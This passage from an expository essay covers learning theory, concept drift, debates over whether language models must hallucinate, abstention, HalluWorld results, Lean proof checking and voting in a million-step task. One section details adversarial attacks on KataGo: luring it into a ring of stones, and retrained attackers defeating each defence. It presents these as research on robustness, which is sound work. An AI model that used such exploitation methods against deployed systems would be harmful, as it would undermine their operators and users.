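| Inductive | Nothing it can learn from | Those that rarely visit ever-smaller regions | Only if the possible cases can be listed |
| Self-adaptive | Later cases, without answers | The same streams | Yes |
| Online | Later cases, with answers after each prediction | Those that visit new regions ever more rarely | Yes |

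All of these results assume a limit on how bad a single mistake can be. Without that limit, even a tiny share of mistakes can be ruinous. A learner can then succeed for every true rule only if the stream contains finitely many different cases, and it can do no better than memorise them. This condition excludes many i.i.d. streams that qualified before, including the one with exact temperatures.

#### No test can show that learning is possible

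It would be useful to check whether a stream allows learning before relying on a learner. Hanneke proved that no procedure can do this reliably if there are infinitely many possible cases. After each new case, the procedure would give a verdict of "learnable" or "not learnable" based on the stream so far. A reliable procedure's probability of being correct would tend to 1 on every stream.

For any such procedure, the proof constructs a stream on which it fails. The stream starts by repeating one setting. If this went on forever, the stream would be learnable, so a reliable procedure must eventually output "learnable" with probability above one half. When it does, the stream switches to settings that have never appeared before, a new one each time. If this went on forever, the stream would not be learnable, so the procedure must eventually output "not learnable" with probability above one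 half. The stream then returns to the first setting and keeps switching in this way.

If the procedure ever fails to change its verdict, we stop switching, and it is wrong about the resulting stream. If it changes its verdict every time, it never settles on one, so it is wrong about this stream whichever verdict is correct. Hanneke concludes that the possibility of learning has to be assumed and can't be established from data, much as Hume argued about the uniformity of nature. When only finitely many cases are possible, however, every stream is learnable, so a procedure that always outputs "learnable" is correct.

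#### When the possible rules are limited

Later work covers the case where the true rule must come from a given class. For every class of rules with two possible answers, *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) determines which streams allow online learning and whether one learner can succeed on all of them. It also extends the results to problems where no rule in the class fits perfectly. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) studies rules with more than two answers.

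Limiting the possible rules can, oddly, mean that no single learner is best. Suppose the machine is safe above a limit that can be any real number. A single limit can label a million readings in only 1,000,001 ways, so a learner that knew the next million readings in advance, but not their answers, could use the halving algorithm to make at most 19 mistakes on them. So for every fixed stream, some learner can learn it. But for any particular learner, the adversary's halving strategy produces a fixed stream and a limit for which that learner is wrong every time. This problem doesn't arise when the true rule could be anything, because far fewer streams are learnable and Blanchard's learner only has to learn those.

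### A rule that keeps changing

So far, the correct answer to each case has stayed the same. But it can change, for example as a machine wears out, and even an online learner can then be relying on outdated answers. Helmbold and Long (1994) studied this kind of drift in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*. In their model, cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but the true rule may change slightly after each case. The drift rate Δ is the largest permitted probability that the rules before and after a change give different answers for a random case.

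A natural method is to use only the m most recent examples and choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. A short window contains too little data, and a long one contains too many outdated answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error rate for a class of VC dimension d is about

d/m + mΔ.

The first term is the usual error from limited data, and the second is how much the rule may have changed during the window. The sum is smallest when m = √(d/Δ), where it equals 2√(dΔ). Collecting data for longer doesn't reduce this minimum, because the extra examples are too old to use.

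No other method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose one limit can move by 0.01% of the temperature range after each reading. To locate the limit to within 1% of the range, the learner needs a reading about that close to it, and only about one reading in 100 is. By the time one arrives, the limit may have moved by another 1%.

Helmbold and Long made this precise for a class that we can picture as n machines, each safe up to its own limit. Each reading is equally likely to come from any of them, and each machine's readings are spread evenly over its range. As Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) restate the result in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, if Δ is at least e⁴ε²/n, where e is about 2.718 and ε is at most 1/e², then for any learner and any moment, however late, some permitted path of drift gives the learner an error rate above ε at that moment. Solving for ε gives the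 floor:

worst-case error rate > √(nΔ) ÷ e², provided nΔ is at most 1.

With ten machines and a drift rate of 0.1%, every limit could move by 0.04 degrees per reading if each range is 40 degrees wide. Then nΔ is 0.01, and dividing its square root, 0.1, by e² (about 7.39) gives a floor of about 1.35%. Slowing the drift a hundredfold lowers the floor only tenfold, to about 0.14%. The same kind of floor applies to halfspaces and to rectangles in many dimensions, because both classes contain copies of this problem.

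Philip Long later found a method whose error rate is at most a constant times √(dΔ), which matches the floor up to a constant factor, but the method is usually too slow to run. It also requires a known limit on the drift, which a learner rarely has. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang removed that requirement, though their error bound is larger by some logarithmic factors. Their learner looks back as far as it can while a single rule in its class still makes few mistakes on every recent stretch of data, and it predicts with that rule. After a sudden change, the old answers soon stop fitting, so the learner looks back less far and recovers as fresh examples arrive. If the drift gradually dies out, the guaranteed error rate tends to zero.

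The guarantees are weaker when the whole distribution of cases and answers can drift. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023), earlier methods used a window of about Δ^(−2/3) examples, where Δ is the limit on drift per step, and guaranteed an error of order Δ^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.1% per step gives a window of 100 examples and an error of about 10%. The paper's new algorithm does not need to know a limit on the drift in advance, and it uses more of the old data when the actual drift is small.

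All these floors apply to drift that the learner can't predict. If wear lowers a machine's limit by exactly 0.01 degrees a day, the date and the temperature together determine whether the machine is safe. A learner that takes the date as an input then faces a fixed rule again, and its mistakes can become as rare as they would without wear. But it must assume that the wear will continue at the same rate.

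## Must language models hallucinate?

A chatbot usually doesn't find out the correct answer after each reply, so the mistake bounds for online learners don't apply to it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that it is still impossible to train one that never hallucinates. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that the errors can be made too rare to matter. Bowen Xu, who didn't work on the first paper, objects that this reply holds only in a closed world.

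### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that always stops and gives one output for each input. In their "formal world", every question has exactly one correct answer. The developer may train the model on any finite number of correct examples. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list all the models in rows and all possible questions in columns, and fill in each model's answers. In this small example, the answers are whole numbers:

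| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **0** | **0** | **3** | **0** |
| Model 2 | 1 | **1** | **0** | **2** |
| Model 3 | 4 | 2 | **0** | **1** |
| Model 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **5** |
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The truth about question 1 is the smallest number that model 1 doesn't give. For question 2 it is the smallest number that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on, so the truth is never one of the answers in bold. Model 1 is therefore wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second on, and model 3 about every question from the third on. Model 3 is right about question 2, but each model can be right about only finitely many questions.

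More training doesn't help, because each stage of each model's training gets its own row. In Xu and colleagues' numbering, the first model after 1,000 examples is at about row 500,000. At that stage it might answer the first 500,000 questions correctly, but is wrong about all the rest.

If a program can list the models, a program can also compute this truth, on which every listed model errs, by running the first few models on each question. This result covers all models whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question, which according to Xu and colleagues includes every existing language model. No program can list exactly the programs that always stop, so for computable models in general, Xu and colleagues prove that each model errs on some computable truth, which may differ from model to model. Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a single truth on which all computable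 models err. No program can compute that truth, because the program would itself be a model that never errs on it.

So every model fails in some computable world, although for every computable world there is a model that makes no mistakes in it. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the theorem rules out a training method that succeeds whatever the truth is. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that hallucination is inevitable in reality, because "the formal world is a part of the real world". This doesn't follow, because they defined the truth based on what the models would say, and there is no reason to think that the questions people ask have answers of that kind.

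### Questions that no program can answer

Language models can't solve some problems even though nobody designed those problems to contradict them. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n letters that uses only A and B. There are 2ⁿ such strings, about 10³⁰ for n = 100, so no polynomial-time model can list them all. If P ≠ NP, polynomial-time models also can't solve every case of some well-known logic and arithmetic puzzles. No program, however long it runs, can decide in every case whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic.

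*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, an AAAI-26 conference paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues, uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a language model gave the right answer a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs. Someone could then solve the halting problem by storing the correct answers for the exceptions in a table and using the model for everything else. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, so any language model must give the right answer a probability of one half or less for infinitely many programs.

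This argument concerns the actual truth about programs, so it is stronger evidence about real models than diagonalization is. But a model also fails in this sense if it answers "I don't know", because it then gives the right answer too little probability, and most people wouldn't call that answer a hallucination.

Both papers accept that outside information can help. Xu and colleagues note that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply if a model learns about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database. Wang and colleagues describe document retrieval as an "absolute escape", but their proof assumes an oracle that always returns the truth, which the model only has to repeat. Real documents contain mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a system that relied on retrieval was about 98.6% accurate, but it scored only 76.5% in a test with 15% noisy data.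 Search engines also can't solve the halting problem in general.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki and colleagues measure how often a model errs rather than how many questions it would get wrong. They give each question a set of acceptable answers and define the hallucination probability as the chance that the model gives an unacceptable answer to a question drawn from a stated distribution. This is the usual error rate, extended to questions with several acceptable answers.

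An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all users ask question 1 from the table, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. Questions 21 onward then make up about one in a million of those asked. The model in row 21 is wrong about all of them, but if it is right about the first 20, its error rate is about one in a million.

The developer must find such a model. Suzuki and colleagues use an algorithm they call Rote Memorizer, which stores each training question with its answer. It repeats the answer when a stored question comes up again and otherwise returns a blank. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the later ones, and all the training answers must be acceptable. The algorithm needs no assumptions about grammar or meaning, or even about whether a program could compute the truth.

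Possible questions can be listed one after another, so memorising is universally consistent here. For any distribution, some finite amount of data brings the hallucination probability below any chosen level. The amount needed depends on the distribution, so this guarantee is non-uniform, and no learner can offer a uniform one. Suzuki and colleagues show that for any learner and any fixed amount of data, some truth and some distribution give an expected error rate of at least one half.

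A uniform guarantee becomes possible if the developer knows roughly how long questions tend to be. Suppose at most a share ε/2 of them is longer than some limit, and there are k possible questions within it. Even if the learner gets every long question wrong, that adds at most ε/2 to its error rate. Among the short questions, it can also afford to miss the rarest ones, as long as their total probability is below ε/2. Each of the others then has a probability of at least ε/(2k), so m training examples all miss a particular one with probability at most e^(−mε/2k). There are at most k of them, so the chance of missing any is at most k times this. Keeping that chance to at most δ requires

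m ≥ (2k/ε) ln(k/δ).

To simplify the calculation, Suzuki and colleagues replace k with a somewhat larger number, the number of symbols in the alphabet raised to the power of the length limit plus one. With 26 letters and a space, and ε = δ = 0.01, their formula gives these amounts:

| Length that at least 99.5% of questions stay within | Training examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 5 characters | 1.9 trillion |
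| 10 characters | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 characters | 1.7 × 10³⁴ |

Even the short question "What is language?", an example from the paper, has 17 characters. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't avoid the problem, because without assumptions about the truth, the data every method needs grows exponentially with length in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues don't think real language models need this much, and they conclude that theorists must use the structure of language to explain how models succeed with less.

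They also conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This is a convincing rebuttal of the diagonal argument, but it is less reassuring about what developers can achieve, because "not enough data" here includes cases where nobody could ever collect enough.

Whether a small error rate is negligible depends on how the model is used, as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge. They point to information theory, where engineers routinely accept such errors. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem shows that long messages can be compressed efficiently if we allow errors on a set of messages that may be very large but is very unlikely to occur.

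### False memories and false generalizations

Suzuki and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the training data come from a different distribution than real questions. Bowen Xu accepts their result for a closed world but argues that intelligent systems have to work in an open one. Part of the guarantee can still hold when the distribution changes, if no question becomes much more common and the acceptable answers stay the same. But Rote Memorizer has no answers to questions that could never have appeared in its training data.

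Bowen Xu distinguishes three sources of error:

- **Environmental change:** something the system learned is no longer true. It may have learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, when the capital is now Beijing.
- **False memorization:** the system's answer contradicts information it has already received. The human equivalent is the Mandela effect, in which many people wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.
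- **False generalization:** past experience fits several conclusions, and the system picks a wrong one, as people did when they concluded that the Earth was the centre of the universe.

He doesn't count errors from environmental change as hallucinations, because they are outdated knowledge. False memorization can in principle be corrected, since the training data are finite and a developer can adjust the model until it reproduces them. He argues that false generalization is inevitable in an open world, because no amount of past data ensures that the next generalization will be right.

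Correcting every false memory also requires a model with enough capacity. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can't reproduce more incompressible information than it can hold. A one-terabyte model, for example, can't recite ten terabytes of random digits. This limits what a particular model can memorize, but it doesn't refute the claim that such errors are correctable in principle, because developers can build larger models.

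#### Objections to the diagonal proof

Bowen Xu agrees that language models must hallucinate but rejects the diagonal proof, partly because a world can be set up to force errors that have nothing to do with generalization. In his example, a tester asks a model for 1+1, rejects the answer 2 and says the answer is 3. After the model learns this, the tester rejects 3 and says the answer is 4. Eventually the tester rejects even "I don't know". The example differs slightly from the proof, where the truth is fixed before training starts and a model that has seen a question in training can answer it correctly from then on. But he is right that a world designed to produce errors is poor evidence about ordinary worlds.

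He also objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them. With enough data and resources, a model could memorize them all and never make a mistake. This is true in theory, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ inputs would remain.

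The objection also weakens his own position. If memorizing every possible input is a legitimate way to avoid errors, it would also work in an open world, provided the correct answers don't change. He rules this out by assuming that no system in an open world can collect and memorize all facts. But if practical limits count there, they should also count when he criticizes the diagonal proof.

His remaining objection is that the proof allows only one correct output per question, although the same fact can be worded in many ways and "I don't know" shouldn't count as an ordinary error. Wang and colleagues' version partly meets this objection. For each model, they choose a question and declare every answer correct except the model's most probable one. But their theorem guarantees only that the wrong answer has a probability of at least about one divided by the number of possible answers. With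 10⁹⁴ possible answers, that could be as low as 10⁻⁹⁴. They also declare "I don't know" wrong if it is the model's most probable answer.

### What would make errors inevitable?

Bowen Xu argues from the fact that a language model maps inputs to outputs. When it receives a new input, it has to generalize from limited experience, which can't guarantee a correct answer. In an open world there is no limit to the new situations and tasks it may face, so he concludes that it can't avoid errors. The last step is weak because, as with the no-free-lunch theorems, the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply that an error will occur.

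Two of his definitions make the conclusion harder to reach. He describes false generalization as missing an answer that a human could infer, which means at least one kind of learner can avoid the error. He also doesn't count outdated knowledge as hallucination, but many of the errors that occur when the future differs from the past will be outdated knowledge.

A further premise could close the gap. Suppose a model must answer an endless series of new questions, and each time it has at least a 0.1% chance of being wrong, whatever happened before. The chance that it answers 10,000 questions without an error is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000, and the chance that it never errs is zero. More generally, the model will almost surely make infinitely many errors if its error probabilities, each calculated given everything that happened before that question, add up to infinity, even if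 they approach zero.

If the probability of error shrinks quickly enough, errors are no longer inevitable. Suppose it is 1% on the first new question and halves with each new question after that. These probabilities add up to 2%, so the model has at least a 98% chance of never making a mistake, even though no particular answer is guaranteed to be correct.

Bowen Xu therefore needs to assume that a system will keep meeting questions its experience doesn't settle, that it will meet them often enough, and that it has to answer them. This is plausible for arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays, which the singleton bound also concerns. It is less plausible for arithmetic, because a system that has found the right rule can do new sums forever without a mistake.

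Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration doesn't prevent hallucination, explicitly assuming that the training data don't help to pick out the few true statements among the unseen ones. Under this assumption, a model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce falsehoods, and one that concentrates on a few has probably picked false ones.

Whether errors can stop also depends on how many truths are possible. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a learner that sees more and more strings from an unknown language and must produce new strings from it. If the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner makes only finitely many errors, even in cases where no learner could identify the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines larger collections and allows the learner to keep making errors as long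 as their rate stays below some limit. Learners can then succeed on more collections, but for at least one collection no learner can meet any limit below 100%.

### Can a model avoid errors by saying "I don't know"?

Kalai and colleagues respond to the inevitability claims by arguing that only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, must hallucinate. They describe a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In OpenAI's summary of the research, they accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can abstain on those.

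Xu and colleagues anticipated this reply. A model may refuse any number of questions, but if it answers one that wasn't in its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. Again, this shows only that an error is possible. If the database program answers that the chemical symbol for gold is Au, it is still right in our world, even if gold has a different symbol in another.

Bowen Xu objects that a system that answers only what it has memorized is not intelligent. This is a good objection to refusing every new question, but a system can also refuse selectively. PQ learners, for example, answer unfamiliar cases if the rules that fit their data agree on the answer. When he criticizes other proofs, he himself says that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". His position is consistent only if he means that no system can answer as widely as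 we want without ever being wrong.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, proves a precise version of this trade-off for formal questions. Mathematicians have long known that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every statement that the axioms of ordinary arithmetic prove and "no" to every statement that they refute. A system that always stops and never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. There must be infinitely many such statements, because a developer could cover a finite number with a table of answers.

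The trade-off changes if the system doesn't always have to reply. It can then search through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves or refutes the statement, so it will eventually answer every question that the axioms settle. But if the axioms don't settle a question, the search never ends, and the user can't tell whether to keep waiting.

In simpler subjects such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, a program can decide every statement correctly. Xu and colleagues still list Presburger arithmetic as a subject where language models are prone to hallucinate, because the time such a program needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A model with limited time could avoid errors there by abstaining on statements it can't finish checking.

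*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes that current language models can abstain reliably. It argues that transformers, the neural networks behind most of them, fill gaps in their training data with plausible inventions. It also argues that they can't detect when an answer lacks support because they have no access to the world, and that no change in rewards or benchmarks can fix this. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini because it abstained more often. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answers are accurate. A model that uses this imperfect information can still make errors, but it can make fewer of them.

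#### Training a second model to catch errors

Bowen Xu also doubts that a second model could solve the problem by detecting the first one's errors. The detector has to generalize from its own training data, so it may misjudge new cases. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by diagonalization, since a correcting model is subject to the same theorem as the model it corrects. The paper describes hallucination as inevitable for any learning system in "open-ended domains", but acknowledges that the proof needs a truth outside the list of models.

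These arguments show that a learned detector can't be guaranteed to catch every error, but they don't limit how much it can help. If a model errs on 5% of questions and a detector catches 90% of those errors, users see wrong answers to only 0.5% of their questions. The detector may also block some correct answers, which is the same trade-off as with abstention. Bowen Xu's argument doesn't apply to checkers that learn nothing from examples, such as a calculator that checks a sum.

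*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a finding by Karbasi and colleagues that hallucination detection is generally impossible to learn from correct statements alone but becomes possible if the training data also include statements labelled as false. Gold's learner, which sees only correct sentences, has the same difficulty.

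## Can an open problem be made closed enough to remove errors?

An engineer who doesn't know whether a machine is safe at 60 degrees can fit a switch that turns it off above 40. The building still gets as hot as before, but nobody needs to know whether the machine is safe at 60. Developers can similarly restrict the cases a learner has to handle, specify the world that determines which answers are right, or have a program check each output before anyone uses it.

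### Restricting the cases

The strictest restriction leaves so few possible cases that someone can test them all. If the thermometer shows only whole degrees and the switch works, the learner only has to answer for the 41 values from 0 to 40. Once it is right about all 41, a hot summer or a hostile operator can change the distribution, meaning how often each value comes up, but that change can't cause errors.

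This depends on the switch working and on wear not changing the correct answers. The switch is simple because "above 40 degrees" is easy to define. A switch that lets through only ordinary photographs of dogs would itself have to be a learned detector, which can misjudge new cases.

Most useful tasks have too many cases to test one by one. The rules of Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones, are short and fixed. But each of the 361 points on a full-size board can be black, white or empty, giving about 10¹⁷² arrangements. The strongest Go programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, so they practise on the positions their own style produces. An opponent with another style can lead them into different positions. This is covariate shift, because the mix of positions changes while the rules still determine the same best moves in each position.

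#### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that exploit this weakness. Their main target was KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that people had used since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. The best-known attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human, although amateurs can beat the attacker.

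In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from ring positions. The original attacker never beat the retrained program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. This extra training used 8% of the computing power that the defence had used. Another attacker won 91% of its games with a method unrelated to rings.

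For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker with less than 5% as much training as the defender won 81% of its games against it. That attacker won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much before each move, so the defence did make attacks harder. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker.

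All three defences worked well against the original attacker, and defending against any fixed attack took few resources. Once the training data includes the attacker's games, the defender is back in a closed world as long as the attacker doesn't change. But a new attacker searches for the remaining errors and then steers every game towards them.

A later defence combines network layers suited to local patterns with layers that relate distant parts of the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that it cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so the figure doesn't show how the network would perform against an attacker trained to beat it. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but nobody appears to have published a test of them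 against newly trained attackers.

### Fixing what counts as true

People may disagree about whether a language model's answer is an error, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might not.

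Their definition, first released in December 2025, requires evaluators to specify three things:

- **Reference world:** the possible states of the world, the history of the interaction and the rules that together settle what is true.
- **View function:** the part of that world that the model can see.
- **Conflict policy:** which source takes priority when sources disagree.

Each claim in the model's output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the Holmes example, the reply is a hallucination if the policy ranks the passage above general knowledge, and correct if the ranking is reversed. Because claims can be unknown, a reference world doesn't have to be closed in Reiter's logical sense, where any claim missing from the records counts as false.

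A reference world can still differ from the real one, for example if it comes from a manual written before the machine began to wear out. The definition also doesn't specify how to divide free text into claims, so evaluators have to decide.

#### HalluWorld

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, applied the definition to three kinds of environment:

- **Gridworlds:** simple simulated rooms with objects, doors, fires and floods. There are 33 levels and 839 questions.
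- **Chess:** positions from real puzzles, followed by 14 random legal moves so that a model can't rely on familiar positions. There are 350 questions.
- **Terminal tasks:** long records of an AI agent typing commands on a Linux computer, with 529 questions about what happened and what state the files are in.

The table shows the share of wrong answers for four of the models. In one version of the chess test, the prompt showed the correct board along with a line of code that described the position with two pieces swapped. The last column covers terminal questions whose correct answer was "cannot determine".

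| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Chess with misleading code | Terminal | Terminal, "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 57.8% | 38.4% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 made about one mistake in 348 chess questions, and about 14 when the code was misleading. Only the view differed between the two versions; the reference world was the same. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what it could see directly, but on 25.3% of those about causes and consequences, such as what a fire or flood would do next. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 25.2% of the questions about causes and consequences with extended reasoning, and on 20.1% without it.

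These environments are closed in the sense that a program can determine every correct answer, but they may not be closed worlds for the learner, because the rooms and file systems may not resemble anything in its training data. A reference world lets evaluators count errors but doesn't itself remove them. It could help developers reduce errors, though, because a simulator can produce any number of new rooms with correct answers. A model trained on these rooms would be in a closed world as long as its test rooms came from the same simulator.

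The terminal results are less certain than the others. GPT-5.4 wrote those questions from records of the file system and rated their clarity and difficulty, so some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The test included only questions rated difficult, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Checking each output

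A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong output. With a sound checker, the system that produces the outputs can be unreliable, because its mistakes never reach the user.

Proof assistants such as Lean provide this for mathematics. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Because the kernel doesn't learn from examples, it has no training distribution that a proof could fall outside, and it applies the same rules to a new kind of proof as to one from a textbook.

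Suppose each attempt by an AI system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof. After 5,000 attempts, the system has a 99.3% chance of having found at least one, and the checker will have rejected all the wrong ones. If the system finds none, the user gets no proof, which is a form of abstention. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions OpenAI's formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as an example of what AI can now do with such tools.

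Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms. They also have to make sure the proof adds no axioms of its own and leaves no gaps, since Lean lets an author mark a step as unfinished. This is easy to check because Lean can list the axioms and gaps a proof depends on.

It is harder to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a controller shuts a machine down at every unsafe temperature, meaning any temperature below 10 or above 40. If the engineer writes "and" instead of "or", the statement covers only temperatures that are both below 10 and above 40. No such temperatures exist, so the statement is true of every controller, including one that never shuts the machine down, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it.

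Formal definitions can also differ from everyday ones. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem about natural numbers. Even experts can disagree about which statement matters. OpenAI's result concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, and a version with no outside force is a separate theorem. Lean can confirm a proof of either statement, but a person has to decide whether it is the one they wanted.

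A proved statement about the physical world also relies on facts that no proof can supply. A proof that a controller runs a machine only between 10 and 40 degrees stays correct after wear lowers the safe limit to 30, but it no longer shows that the machine is safe. Many questions also have no sound checker. A program can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors, but it can check a stranger's birthday only against a record, which may be wrong or missing.

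### A million steps without a mistake

An error rate that sounds tiny can still be too high for a long task. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a faultless million-step run is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

A 95% chance of completing a million steps without an error would require an error rate of about one in 19.5 million per step. By the PAC formula, a learner in a closed world with a class of a million rules would need about 359 million examples to guarantee that rate with 99% confidence.

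In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reached this level of reliability with a language model that was wrong about once in 1,000 steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At that error rate, the chance of completing it without a mistake would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

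The task was split so that each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt. The model therefore never had to work with a long record of earlier moves.

#### Why voting works

For each move, Meyerson and colleagues asked the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The wrong answer now wins by k. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the swapped one. This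 holds for every such pair of sequences, so

odds that the right answer wins = (p/(1 − p))ᵏ.

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the odds are 999³, or about a billion to one. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Error rate of a single answer | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
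| 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 97.6% |

Longer tasks need little extra work per step. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the required lead from three to four would be enough for a task about 1,000 times as long.

Voting depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each call produced 100 moves and 1% of moves were wrong, only about 37% of the answers would be entirely right, and it would take many more calls to get enough matching answers. In Meyerson and colleagues' theory, the cost of running the model grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

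The formula also assumes that errors are independent. To bring them closer to independence, Meyerson and colleagues discarded every answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps, but this happened much more often when they kept the long and badly formatted answers.

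With these precautions, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed the whole puzzle without a mistake. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

#### When voting makes things worse

The puzzle is about as closed as a task can be. The prompt supplied a correct strategy, the positions of the disks were all the relevant information, and a short conventional program could have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether a model can reliably follow clear instructions, which they distinguish from working out what to do.

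Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some step and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of being right to about 23%. One such step would probably spoil a run of a million steps. Voting removes random errors but not shared ones, and copies of one model can share errors because they have the same training. If a learner has seen only temperatures below 40 degrees and wrongly extends "safe" to 60, asking it a hundred times will produce a hundred votes for "safe".

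A checker avoids this weakness because the correct proof only has to turn up once. For the system that finds one correct proof in 1,000 attempts, voting would almost certainly pick a wrong answer if the wrong attempts tended to agree.

### Easy questions, answered every time

Splitting a task into easy steps helps only if the steps are easy for the model. Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

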